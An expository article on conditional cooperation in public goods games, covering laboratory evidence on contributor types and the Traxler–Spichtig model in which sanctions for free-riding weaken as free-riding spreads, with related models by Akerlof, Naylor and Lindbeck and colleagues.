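# Social norms, sanctions and conditional cooperation: models in which the penalty for free-riding weakens as free-riding spreads

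## Public goods games and people who contribute only if others do

A public good is something that everyone in a group can use, whether or not they helped to provide it. Examples include clean air, a village water system, and the output of a team that splits its pay equally. Someone who benefits from the good without contributing is a free-rider. Many people contribute, although nearly everyone would free-ride if people cared only about their own earnings. A large share of those who contribute are conditional cooperators, who do so only when enough others do.

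One family of models in game theory and behavioural economics attributes this behaviour to a social norm. People who free-ride pay a penalty for breaking the norm, such as disapproval, exclusion or guilt. The penalty is strong when free-riders are rare and weakens as they become more common, so the same person may contribute when most others do but free-ride when few do. Much of the evidence for and against this explanation and its rivals comes from a simple laboratory game.

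### The linear public goods game

In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used, four players receive 20 tokens each. Every player decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project. A token that a player keeps is worth one token to that player. A token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including the person who gave it. If g is a player's own contribution and G is the sum of all four contributions, the player earns

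20 − g + 0.4 × G

Giving a token therefore costs the giver 1 and brings back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 1.6 for every token given. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that each player gives either everything or nothing:

| Players who give all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
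| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |

If all four players contribute, each earns 32 tokens. If all four free-ride, each earns only 20, the worst result for the group. Yet any single player does better by keeping the tokens. Switching to free-riding raises a player's earnings from 32 to 44 when the three others contribute, and from 8 to 20 when none of them do. The gain is 12 tokens however many others contribute. Free-riding is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns a player the most whatever the others do.

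A player gains 12 tokens by free-riding whether the others contribute or free-ride. Someone who contributes only when others do therefore cannot be doing it for the tokens, and must be responding to something outside the payoff formula.

Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) describe the general form of the game in *Social norms and human cooperation*. The experimenter multiplies the common pot by a number larger than 1 but smaller than the number of players, and shares it out equally. Here the multiplier is 1.6 and there are four players. The prisoner's dilemma is the special case with two players who can give only everything or nothing. Selfish players still give nothing when the game is repeated a fixed number of times. They have no reason to give in the last round, so they have no later cooperation to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

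### Asking people for a plan

In an ordinary round of this game, it is hard to tell why somebody gives 10 tokens. The person may always give 10, or may expect the others to give 10 and want to match them. The strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967, avoids this problem by asking people to state what they would do in response to every possible behaviour of the others, before they learn which one applies.

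Fischbacher and colleagues had each subject make two decisions. The first, the "unconditional contribution", was a single number of tokens from 0 to 20. The subject then filled in a table with 21 entries, one for each average amount that the other three group members might give, writing beside each how much they would give in response. Both decisions could count for money. A throw of a four-sided die picked one member of each group whose table would apply, and the other three gave their unconditional contributions. For example, if those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, their average was 6, and the fourth member gave the amount they had written beside 6. If that amount was 5, the project received 23 tokens and paid everyone 9.2, leaving the fourth member with 24.2.

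The subjects knew they would play only once, so they could not build a reputation or get others to give more later. A selfish person should therefore have written 0 in all 21 places.

The 44 subjects were first-year undergraduates in Zurich who were not studying economics, and all of them correctly answered ten control questions about the payoffs. Twenty-two, or half, were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with the average contribution of the others. Thirteen, about 30%, were free-riders who wrote 0 throughout. Six more (14%) roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less and less as the others gave more, which made their tables hump-shaped. The remaining three fitted no category: one offered a single token whatever the others gave, and two filled in tables that looked random.

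Only four of the conditional cooperators exactly matched the others' average contribution at every level. Most gave somewhat less than the others did, which Fischbacher and colleagues describe as a "self-serving bias". Only 11.9% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average.

### How common the types are

Forty-four students in one city are a thin basis for a general claim, but the pattern has held up. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. They found that the studies had not always used the same criteria to sort people, so they tightened the definitions and sorted everyone again. By the figures that Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take from that analysis, 61.3% were conditional cooperators, 19.2% were free-riders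 and 10.4% had the hump-shaped pattern, which later authors often call "triangle" cooperation. (One table in the 2026 paper labels the 10.4% as full contributors. That must be a slip, since Thöni and Volk call unconditional cooperation above the minimum very rare.)

How closely people must match others' contributions to count as conditional cooperators depends partly on the definition. Hausladen and colleagues also list an alternative classification that splits conditional cooperators into two groups, with 38.8% of people matching others about one for one and 18.9% responding more weakly.

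In a newer study, Hausladen and colleagues assembled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated games and sorted the players by what they gave in the first round. Those who gave at most a tenth of their tokens counted as free-riders (14.0%), those who gave at least nine tenths as full contributors (27.6%), and everyone in between as conditional cooperators (58.4%). The last figure is only weak support for Thöni and Volk's 61.3%, because first-round giving doesn't show whether a person's contribution depends on what others give. A person who gives half their tokens may be responding to a guess about the others or may simply like giving half.

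When the same team classified players by their contributions over the whole game, 21.4% were "switchers", who went back and forth between giving and withholding with little regard for what others gave. The correlation between their contributions and those of their group was 0.14, compared with 0.41 for other players. Switchers made up 41% of players in seven-round games and none in thirty-round games, so many of them may still have been deciding how to play.

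In Thöni and Volk's reanalysis, still the best source for these shares, about six in ten people say their contribution would depend on what others contribute, and one in five free-ride regardless.

The same person may be classified differently in different games. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had 138 online workers and 152 Nottingham students play eight prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in their payoffs. In each game, one player moved first and the other could respond. More than 70% of the subjects changed their plan for responding at least once, and the share of conditional cooperators ranged from 27% to 48% across the games. People were more willing to return cooperation when defecting would have gained them little and cost the other player a lot.

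People behave more consistently when payoffs stay fixed, though some still change. In one experiment that Baader and colleagues review, half the subjects chose the same type of plan in all three games they played over five months. Thöni and Volk found similar shares across experiments with different group sizes and returns, which is a little puzzling. However, they compared different people in different laboratories, while Baader and colleagues watched the same people respond to a change in payoffs. "Conditional cooperator" is safest as a description of what someone does in a particular game.

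### Why contributions fall over repeated rounds

When people play the game for several rounds, contributions usually start well above zero and then fall. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter that Fehr and Fischbacher describe, subjects began by giving about half their tokens, and by the tenth round most gave nothing.

Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively attributed the decline in contributions from round to round to the mix of types. Some people never give, and most conditional cooperators give slightly less than the others. The average in each round is therefore lower than those who tried to match it expected, so they give less in the next.

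A single free-rider can drive down contributions in a group of people who match what others give. Suppose one player in a group of four gives nothing, while the other three start at 10 tokens each and then give exactly the average of what the others gave in the previous round. Each of the three sees two contributions of 10 and one of 0, so each gives 6.7 in the second round. They give 4.4 in the third round and about 2 by the fifth. Contributions also fall without a free-rider if players only partly match each other. If four players start at 12 tokens and each gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, each gives 1.6 by round ten.

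Beliefs partly explain why contributions fall. Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018) write in *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation* that if many people give less than they expect others to give, their expectations are jointly too optimistic. They then lower their expectations and cut their contributions again.

This is probably not the only cause of the decline. In a stable group, some selfish players have reason to give early on, to keep the conditional cooperators giving, and then to stop as the end approaches. Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, also reports the argument that people who give by mistake at first will give less as they learn. Some economists even suspect that apparent conditional cooperators are mostly confused about the game. But learning is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because contributions start high again when the same people begin a new game in a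 new group, as Fehr and Schurtenberger note.

Contributions do not fall in every group. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) ran a ten-round game with 2,591 villagers in 134 Honduran villages, in fixed groups of five. Contributions split early into a high path and a low path, and few players switched later. They estimate that a change in what the rest of the group gave in one round changed a player's own giving in the next by about the same amount. Such matching can sustain high early contributions as well as spread low ones.

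### Norms and sanctions

Fehr and Schurtenberger define a social norm as a commonly known standard of behaviour, based on widely shared views about how members of a group ought to behave in a given situation. A shared habit is therefore not a norm unless people also think they ought to follow it, and a norm can persist even when people often disobey it.

They argue that the norm in public goods games is conditional, requiring each person to contribute at least as much as the others do on average. A person should therefore give everything if the others do, but may give little if the others give little, and nobody can fairly complain. An unconditional rule such as "be selfless" would fit the experiments badly, since it gives people no reason to cut their contributions when others do.

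*Social Norms and the Indirect Evolution of Conditional Cooperation* (Traxler and Spichtig, 2010) follows the sociologist James Coleman in defining norms as rules of conduct enforced by internal or external sanctions. Internal sanctions are the rule-breaker's own guilt, remorse or loss of self-esteem. External sanctions come from other people, who may show disapproval, exclude the offender or, in some experiments, pay to reduce the offender's earnings. Fehr and Schurtenberger leave enforcement out of their definition, but they also expect a breach to bring some disapproval automatically. They do not assume that this disapproval will be enough to make people comply.

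The distinction between internal and external sanctions helps in interpreting experiments. A subject in Zurich who filled in a contribution table faced no punishment stage and no later rounds. If any sanction influenced that person's choices, it was almost certainly guilt, or the thought of what others would say if they knew.

Psychologists also distinguish between descriptive and injunctive norms. A descriptive norm is what most people are seen or believed to do, and an injunctive norm is what most people are believed to approve of. The two often differ. For example, a park may be full of litter even though nearly everyone disapproves of it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes a similar distinction between empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others will do, and normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. On Bicchieri's account,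 a social norm guides behaviour when enough people are willing to follow it provided they hold both kinds of expectation.

The contribution table varies only how much others contribute and does not tell the subject what those others approve of. If subjects contribute more when others do, this shows that they respond to a descriptive norm, but not whether they do so out of a sense of obligation.

Economists disagree about the role of sanctions in conditional cooperation. Traxler and Spichtig argue that sanctions weaken as free-riding spreads, so people who contribute when others do stop once the penalty no longer outweighs the cost of contributing. The opposite position is that sanctions strengthen as free-riding spreads, so free-riders would face the strongest sanctions where free-riding is already common. Others hold that conditional cooperation needs no sanctions, because people who dislike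 unequal outcomes or like to repay kindness will match what others give.

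## How a weakening penalty makes cooperation conditional

Traxler and Spichtig model a large society in which everyone makes a single choice, to contribute to a public good or to free-ride. Contributing costs c. A free-rider avoids this cost but bears a penalty for breaking the norm. The sanction function, s(n), gives the size of this penalty, which shrinks as n, the share of the population that free-rides, grows.

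People differ in their norm sensitivity, θ, which is how heavily they weigh the penalty against the cost of contributing. Someone with θ = 0 cares only about the material payoff. If v(n) is the value of the public good, which falls as free-riding spreads, the two choices are worth

- v(n) − c to a contributor
- v(n) − θ × s(n) to a free-rider

Both enjoy v(n), and in a large population one person's choice makes no noticeable difference to it. It therefore cancels out, and a person contributes if

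θ × s(n) > c

In the Zurich game, c would be the 12 tokens that a player gains by keeping everything.

Traxler and Spichtig assume that the penalty s(n) is positive when nobody free-rides, never rises as n rises, and reaches zero when everybody free-rides. They reason that when many people break a norm, those who break it feel less guilty and face less disapproval, and that once everyone free-rides, nobody regards it as wrong.

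Dividing both sides of the rule by s(n) gives the cooperation threshold, c/s(n). People whose norm sensitivity is above the threshold contribute, and everyone else free-rides. As free-riding spreads, s(n) shrinks and the threshold rises, so people who were just above it stop contributing.

### From individual cut-offs to a contribution schedule

In an example with made-up numbers, the penalty is s(n) = 4(1 − n), so it falls steadily from 4 when nobody free-rides to 0 when everybody does. The variable θ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

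Each person now contributes only while the share of free-riders is below their own cut-off, 1 − c/(4θ). If contributing costs 1, a person of average sensitivity (θ = 1) contributes as long as fewer than 75% of people free-ride. The cut-off is 50% for someone half as sensitive and 87.5% for someone twice as sensitive. A person with θ of 0.25 or less never contributes, because even the full penalty of 4, multiplied by their sensitivity, is no more than the cost of contributing.

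Adding up these cut-offs gives the share of people who are willing to contribute at each level of free-riding:

| Share of free-riders | Penalty | Threshold if c = 1 | Willing to contribute if c = 1 | Threshold if c = 2 | Willing to contribute if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.25 | 93% | 0.5 | 84% |
| 25% | 3 | 0.33 | 91% | 0.67 | 75% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 84% | 1 | 50% |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 2% |
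| 90% | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.1% | 5 | 0% |
| 100% | 0 | none high enough | 0% | none high enough | 0% |

As in the experiments, more people contribute when others do. Everyone in the example is either a free-rider or a conditional cooperator. Nobody contributes unconditionally, because as free-riding spreads, the penalty eventually falls too low to make even the most sensitive person contribute. This agrees fairly well with Thöni and Volk's finding that unconditional cooperation is very rare.

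Whether someone is a conditional cooperator or a free-rider also depends on the cost, c. About 7% of people would never contribute when c is 1, and 16% when c is 2. The same person can therefore be a conditional cooperator when c is low and a free-rider when it is high, which is roughly what Baader and colleagues observed when they changed the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

The model matches the experiments much less closely for individuals. In the model, each person switches once, from contributing to not contributing, and the schedule is smooth only because different people switch at different points. Most conditional cooperators in Zurich instead gave a little more for each increase in what the others gave, which a yes-or-no model cannot reproduce. It also cannot reproduce the hump-shaped tables of about a tenth of subjects, who cut their contributions when others gave a lot. If the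 penalty never rises with free-riding, anyone willing to contribute when half the others do must also be willing when nearly all of them do.

### Where the share of free-riders settles

People's choices depend on how many others free-ride, and together those choices determine how many do. A share of free-riders can last only if it reproduces itself. Let Φ(x) stand for the share of people whose norm sensitivity is x or lower, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution of θ. The condition for an equilibrium is then

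n = Φ(c/s(n))

The right-hand side is the share of people who want to free-ride when the current share is n. In the example with c = 1, if 7.2% of people free-ride, the penalty is 3.71 and the threshold is 1/3.71, or about 0.27. In a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, 7.2% of people fall below 0.27, so the share of free-riders stays at 7.2%. If 50% of people were free-riding, the threshold would be 0.5 and only 16% would want to free-ride, so many of the free-riders would start contributing.

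The condition also holds at n = 0.83 and at n = 1. To see which of the three states a society would end up in, one needs a rule for how people adjust. Spichtig and Traxler (2007), in *Social Norms and the Evolution of Conditional Cooperation*, an earlier version of the model, suppose that people observe the current share of free-riders and use it to decide what to do in the next period. Applied to the example with c = 1, this rule gives the following:

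- Near n = 0.07, small disturbances die out. If free-riding rises by one percentage point, it is less than a tenth of a point above its old level in the next period.
- Near n = 0.83, disturbances grow. One extra point of free-riding becomes about four points in the next period, and the share goes on rising to 100%. One point fewer starts a return to 7%. This is the tipping point.
- At n = 1 there is no penalty, so nobody has a reason to contribute. If a few people did so anyway, the penalty would still be too weak to keep them contributing.

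Universal free-riding is always an equilibrium in Traxler and Spichtig's model, because they assume that the penalty vanishes when everyone free-rides. They also prove that at least one other equilibrium exists if, at some share of free-riders below 100%, fewer people want to free-ride than currently do. Some people would free-ride even if nobody else did, so when nobody free-rides, more people want to than do. The two numbers must therefore be equal at some share in between, and that share is an equilibrium.

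Whether universal free-riding is stable depends on how many people are extremely sensitive to the norm. A normal distribution of sensitivity includes hardly any such people, so universal free-riding is stable in the example. Traxler and Spichtig also show a case in which it is unstable and the society settles at a high level of free-riding, with some people still contributing.

### Why restoring the old cost does not restore cooperation

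Suppose that contributing becomes more expensive. The penalty function and the people stay the same:

| Cost of contributing | Cooperative state (share of free-riders) | Tipping point | Is universal free-riding stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 83% | Yes |
| 2 | 26% | 50% | Yes |
| 2.1 | 35% | 39% | Yes |
| 2.2 | None | None | Yes |

When the cost doubles from 1 to 2, free-riding in the cooperative state rises from 7% to 26%. If the penalty stayed at its old strength, the higher cost alone would raise free-riding to 18%. The other eight points come from feedback, as each new free-rider weakens the penalty for everyone else.

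The higher cost also makes cooperation more fragile. At a cost of 1, a scandal or a bad year would destroy cooperation only if it pushed free-riding above 83%. At a cost of 2, the threshold is 50%. As the cost rises further, the cooperative state and the tipping point move closer together until they meet at a cost of about 2.10, where about 37% of people free-ride. Above that cost, only universal free-riding remains. Raising the cost from 2.1 to 2.2 therefore increases free-riding from 35% to 100%, although earlier increases had only gradual effects.

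The collapse can be slow. If the cost jumps from 1 to 2.2 and people adjust once per period, the percentage of free-riders goes from 7 to 21, 27, 31, 34, 37, 40, 44, 48, 55, 67, 91 and finally 100. For several periods, free-riding rises by only three or four points at a time, and an observer might reasonably expect it to level off.

The outcome depends on when the cost returns to 1. If it returns when 67% of people free-ride, which is below the old tipping point of 83%, free-riding falls to 31% in the next period, then to 10%, and soon back to 7%. If the cost returns one period later, when 91% free-ride, the penalty is only 0.37 and a person needs a norm sensitivity above 2.7 to contribute. Almost nobody is that sensitive, so free-riding rises to 100% and stays there.

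The cost, the penalty function and the people are then the same as when 93% of people contributed, but the outcome is different because it depends on past events. This dependence is called hysteresis. Once everyone free-rides, lowering the cost further doesn't help, because contributing still costs something and the penalty for free-riding is zero. Cooperation returns only if enough people contribute at the same time to restore the penalty. At a cost of 1, that means more than 17% of the population.

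Hysteresis depends on the penalty weakening as free-riding spreads. If the penalty were 2 at every level of free-riding, 16% of people would free-ride when the cost was 1 and 58% when it was 2.2. The share would return to 16% if the cost fell back to 1. Nobody would be a conditional cooperator, because each person's choice would depend only on the cost and their own sensitivity.

The claim that no reduction in cost can restore cooperation depends on the penalty falling all the way to zero. If a tenth of the full penalty survived universal free-riding, perhaps as guilt, the penalty would be s(n) = 0.4 + 3.6(1 − n). At a cost of 1, a society where cooperation had collapsed would still be stuck, with more than 99% of people free-riding. But lowering the cost to 0.8 would start a recovery, and the cost could later return to 1 without another collapse.

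In a model of this kind, the mix of types found in laboratory games can occur together with a decline in contributions. In the example, about a fifth of people would be unconditional free-riders, as in Thöni and Volk's reanalysis, only if the cost were around 2.3, and at that cost no cooperative state exists. This does not establish that the decline in laboratory games is such a collapse, because the calculation uses invented numbers and assumes a large population.

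### Akerlof's theory of social custom

The assumption that sanctions weaken as free-riding spreads is older than the literature on conditional cooperation. The economist George Akerlof used it in *A Theory of Social Custom, of which Unemployment may be One Consequence* (Akerlof, 1980). He assumed that people who disobey a custom lose reputation, and showed that this loss can sustain the custom even when people would otherwise gain by breaking it. The paper's main application is to wages. If custom requires a "fair" wage above the level at which everyone could find work, employers do not hire cheaper workers, and some people remain unemployed against their will.

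Akerlof's formal analysis shows that a custom can persist even if people regard disobedience as less serious when it is common. The same society can have more than one equilibrium, and the custom survives in some of them. Akerlof begins with the opposite argument, that such a custom should disappear. In that argument, a few people with unusual tastes break the custom for the money. Belief in it then weakens, parents become less likely to pass on the values behind it, and more people break it until it is gone.

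Akerlof's account separates belief in a custom from obedience to it, whereas Traxler and Spichtig make the penalty depend only on the share of free-riders. Naylor (1989), in *A Social Custom Model of Collective Action*, models Akerlof's distinction compactly. Reputation depends on how many people believe in the custom, and belief spreads when more people obey than believe. Believers also feel some guilt when they free-ride, however many others do the same, and non-believers feel less or none. As a result, the model has a range of stable participation levels instead of a single one, so a group can stay at the low end even though the high end would also be stable.

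Romer (1984), in *The Theory of Social Custom*, objected that sanctions in Akerlof's model jumped abruptly with the size of the violation and that the model "borders on the unmanageable". Romer let sanctions vary continuously instead, which made the model much simpler, and found that costly customs and involuntary unemployment could still persist. Traxler and Spichtig avoid the issue by allowing only full contribution or none.

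### Why differences between people matter

Workers can free-ride on trade unions because a wage agreement often covers those who have not joined. Booth, in *The free rider problem and a social custom model*, first published in 1985, used Akerlof's idea to explain why workers join without compulsion. At the time, agreements that made membership compulsory covered only about a quarter of British employees, so compulsion could not fully explain membership. In Booth's model, members gain a reputation for not being a "scab", which is worth more when more of the workforce belongs.

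Booth assumed that all workers were identical, so they all switch at the same level of membership, and the only stable outcomes are that everyone joins or nobody does. The same would be true of the running example if everyone had θ = 1. At a cost of 1, everyone would contribute if free-riding were below 75%, and nobody would if it were above. The cooperative state would have no free-riders, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence from either unions or experiments.

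Naylor showed that differences between people remove this all-or-nothing result. A person joins a collective action if their sensitivity to reputation exceeds the cost divided by the share of people who join. The running example differs only in the scale of θ and its bell-shaped distribution. If sensitivities vary widely enough, there can be a stable state in which many people join and some free-ride, along with a critical mass below which participation falls to zero. Naylor also found that a rising cost reduces participation and eventually removes the cooperative state. *Strikes, Free Riders, and Social Customs* (Naylor, 1989), a companion article, applied the same approach to strikes and again found stable levels of partial support.

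Another of Naylor's variations lets free-riders gain reputation among themselves, as strike-breakers might in a workplace where most people ignore the strike. Participation is then worth its cost only when contributors are in the majority, so the critical mass of contributors is always above one half. In the running example with a cost of 1, this change would lower the tipping point from 83% free-riders to about 34%, so cooperation would no longer be fairly robust, as it is when the sanction only fades to nothing.

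### Work norms in the welfare state

The same feedback can operate in a whole economy. In *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State*, Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1999) assumed that individuals feel the norm of living off their own work more strongly when more of the population follows it. Living off public transfers therefore carries a smaller psychological penalty when many others do so.

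Individuals in this model decide whether to work or live off transfers, and they vote on how large the transfers should be. Traxler and Spichtig's model has no such vote and takes the cost of contributing, c, as given. Here, a more generous transfer raises the cost of following the work norm, so voters in effect help to set c. The model therefore determines both the size of the transfer and the strength of the norm.

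*Social Norms, the Welfare State, and Voting* (Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull, 1996), a forerunner of the article, derived multiple equilibria from this feedback. It also showed that a gradual change in outside conditions can make the political outcome jump, much as a small increase in cost destroys cooperation in the running example.

In a later article, *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics* (2003), Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull let the work norm adjust only some time after the number of beneficiaries has changed. They found that a temporary change in unemployment can then have a persistent effect on that number. They also found that when the norm weakens as the share of beneficiaries rises, voters choose less generous benefits than they otherwise would. This suggests that people who foresee the erosion of a norm may vote to keep the cost of following it low, a safeguard that the running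 example lacks.

These theoretical results show that the argument needs a private gain from breaking a norm and a penalty that weakens as more people break it, but does not depend on a particular kind of public good or on small groups. They do not establish that work norms weaken as benefit claims rise.

### What the model leaves out

Traxler and Spichtig take s(n) as given. In the 2007 version, they state that they do not study why people take part in costly enforcement and assume that some mechanism punishes free-riders. This omission is minor if the penalty is guilt, which nobody else has to impose, but it matters more if the penalty is disapproval or exclusion.

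Someone must then express the disapproval or refuse the free-rider's company, which may take time, damage a friendship or provoke retaliation. The model's payoffs don't include these drawbacks. A person could contribute to the public good but leave the punishing to others, a problem known as second-order free-riding. If many contributors did this, the penalty could be weak even where free-riding was rare. The formula 4(1 − n) fits a society in which every contributor disapproves of free-riders equally strongly, but the model contains no reason for them to do so.

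The model also assumes that people either know the distribution of norm sensitivity or can work out the share of free-riders from the amount of the public good. In practice, they may misjudge how many others contribute. At a cost of 2, cooperation in a society with 26% free-riders could collapse if everyone came to believe that the figure was 60%, because 69% would then decide to free-ride, which is even more than people had believed.

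The static model also doesn't explain where the norm comes from. It starts with a penalty for free-riding already in place and a fixed distribution of norm sensitivity. Traxler and Spichtig let that distribution evolve only in a further part of their analysis. Booth likewise sets aside how a union gets its first members. The gap is most noticeable after a collapse, when the penalty is zero and more than a sixth of the population would have to start contributing together, at a cost of 1, before joining them was in anyone's interest.

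## Why sanctions might weaken when free-riding is common

Traxler and Spichtig justify their assumption that the sanction declines by citing two models of reputation, one by Giacomo Corneo and one by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. In both models, the penalty can also grow as free-riding spreads. There are simpler explanations for a decline: fewer people may be left to do the punishing, enforcers may be overstretched, free-riding may no longer seem wrong, or people may be unwilling to punish alone. Each explanation implies a different sanction function, s(n), and so a different tipping point.

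### Fewer people left to punish

Suppose that only contributors punish, perhaps because a free-rider who complained about free-riding would look like a hypocrite. If every contributor imposes the same penalty on every free-rider, the total is proportional to the share of contributors:

s(n) = s(0) × (1 − n)

The penalty in the running example has this form. *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation* (Huang, Chen and Wang, 2018) uses a similar rule for groups of five. All punishers contribute, and each fines every free-rider 1 unit. Free-riding gains a player only 0.4 units, so even one punisher makes it unprofitable.

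The penalty's straight-line decline depends on individual sanctions adding up. If a single refusal to cooperate imposes the full penalty, a free-rider who deals with ten people escapes it only when all ten are also free-riders. The expected penalty is then proportional to 1 − n¹⁰, where n is the share of people who free-ride, and it keeps 65% of its strength even when that share is 90%. If each contributor has time to rebuke only one free-rider, the average free-rider receives (1 − n)/n rebukes, which is nine when 10% of people free-ride and one when half do.

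This explanation is the most vulnerable to second-order free-riding. Punishment is itself a public good, because everyone gains when a free-rider reforms, including contributors who did not punish. In Huang and colleagues' game, punishing a free-rider costs 0.7 units, split among the punishers. A contributor who never punishes therefore earns at least as much as a punisher in the same group.

If only some contributors punish, the penalty is weaker at every level of free-riding. In the running example with a cost of 1, if only half of contributors punish, the effect is the same as doubling the cost of contributing, and the tipping point falls from 83% to 50%. If fewer than about 48% punish, the cooperative state disappears.

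### Overstretched enforcers

Specialists often do the punishing. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, point out that police forces and tax agencies depend on trained staff, whose numbers they cannot increase at short notice. Suppose that enforcers can impose E penalties in a population of N people. With nN violators, each violator's chance of punishment is the smaller of 1 and E/(nN), so for a penalty of size F

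s(n) = F × min(1, E/(nN))

This function is flat until violators outnumber the available penalties, and then falls. It never reaches zero, because even when everyone breaks the rule, some people happen to be penalized.

In a town of 1,000 people whose enforcers can impose 100 penalties per period, punishment is certain as long as no more than 10% free-ride. The chance of punishment falls to 50% when 20% free-ride and to 20% when half do. If the penalty is 4, the cost of contributing is 1 and people's norm sensitivity is as in the running example, about 7% free-ride in the cooperative state. If free-riding passes the tipping point of 29%, it rises to nearly 100%. The tipping point is 83% when the penalty instead falls in a straight line as free-riding spreads.

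Doubling the capacity to 200 penalties removes the bad equilibrium. Free-riding falls from nearly 100% to 69%, 39%, 15% and then 7% in successive periods. The extra enforcers could leave after the third period, because free-riding is then below the old tipping point. The town also ends up imposing fewer penalties, with 67 per period in the cooperative state compared with 100 when nearly everyone free-rode.

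In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, Kleiman (2009) describes how more enforcement capacity can reduce both violations and the amount of punishment, and how a temporary increase in capacity can have lasting results. Neither effect is guaranteed. Bond and Hagerty, who allow for moderate and severe offences, find that more enforcement resources can make crime worse.

Announcing an order of punishment can sometimes replace extra enforcement capacity. In Kleiman's example, Al and Bob each pay $10 to comply with a rule or risk a $15 penalty, and the enforcer can punish only one of them. If both violate the rule, each expects to lose only $7.50, so both prefer to violate it. If the enforcer announces that it will punish Al when both violate, Al is certain to be penalized for a violation, so he complies. That leaves Bob as the only possible target, so he complies too. *Rule Enforcing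 Through Ordering* (2023) applies the idea to traffic fines in large cities, where there are far more minor offences than staff can handle.

The formula assumes that enforcers can identify violators. Bond and Hagerty's enforcers see only noisy signals of who has offended, so they may investigate an innocent person and miss a lone offender. The penalty therefore differs less between low and high crime. Enforcement capacity may also respond to violations over time. *Noncompliance and the limits of coercion* (Huckfeldt, 1989) assumes that a government devotes more resources to enforcement as violations increase, but retreats once they pass a saturation point, as police did with marijuana at rock concerts after the mid-1960s. The penalty can then rise before it falls.

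Paid enforcers do not have to choose between punishing and avoiding the effort, but second-order free-riding can still occur earlier, when people decide whether to help pay for enforcement. Baker and Miceli (2024) argue in *Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game* that even funded enforcers' threats lose credibility when crime is high if their budgets are limited.

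### Common behaviour seems less wrong

People may also judge whether a behaviour is acceptable by how common it is, in effect inferring an injunctive norm from a descriptive one. Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* and found that a behaviour's frequency consistently influenced people's moral judgement of it. Lindström told Karolinska Institutet (2017) that this could help explain changing attitudes to public goods.

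A survey analysis in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* found a correlation of 0.84 between how common and how appropriate people considered 150 behaviours in particular situations. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism, since people may do more of what they already consider appropriate. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* also found that, in a prisoner's dilemma, rarity alone was not enough to make people punish a behaviour.

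A simple rule gives one possible sanction function, though the idea is consistent with others. Suppose each onlooker has observed ten people and disapproves of free-riding only if fewer than half of them free-rode. Then 92% of onlookers disapprove when 25% of the population free-rides, 38% when half do, and 2% when three quarters do. The penalty hardly changes at first, drops steeply around the halfway mark and then almost vanishes.

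The penalty for free-riding depends on the behaviour people see, which may not be typical. If free-riders are more visible than contributors, the penalty can collapse while most people still contribute.

Much of the penalty for free-riding may be guilt, which weakens when the free-rider's view of the behaviour changes. If so, second-order free-riding, where people leave the punishing to others, is a problem only for the rest of the penalty, and only if showing disapproval requires a confrontation or a boycott.

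### What free-riding reveals about character

Free-riding marks a person as unusually selfish when nearly everyone contributes, but it reveals little about them when most people free-ride. So the sanction seems to weaken as free-riding spreads, though this reasoning leaves out the reputation of contributors.

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, model people who differ in how much they care about contributing. Observers cannot see this concern directly, but they know that those who care most are the ones who contribute. They therefore judge contributors by the average concern of all contributors, and free-riders by the average concern of all free-riders. Two quantities follow:

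- The stigma of free-riding is the population average minus the free-riders' average.
- The honour of contributing is the contributors' average minus the population average.

A free-rider bears the stigma and gives up the honour, so the reputational penalty is the sum of the two. Traxler and Spichtig's sanction function likewise includes rewards that a free-rider loses.

Suppose concern is evenly spread from 0 to 1. If 10% of people free-ride, their average is 0.05 and the contributors' average is 0.55. The population average is 0.5, so the stigma is 0.45 and the honour 0.05. If 90% free-ride, the stigma is 0.05 and the honour 0.45. Stigma has almost disappeared, but contributing now earns much more honour, so the penalty, which is the sum of the two, is 0.5 in both cases.

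Other distributions give different results. The bell-curve column below is in standard deviations, and the others use the scale from 0 to 1:

| Share of free-riders | Concern evenly spread | Few very selfish people | Few very generous people | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.60 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 1.95 |

The penalty falls steadily as free-riding spreads if more people are found at each higher level of concern, so that only a few are very selfish. Less selfish people then join those few and quickly raise the free-riders' average concern, while the contributors' average changes little. If the distribution is reversed, so that only a few people are very generous, the penalty rises. If concern follows a bell curve, the penalty falls and then rises again.

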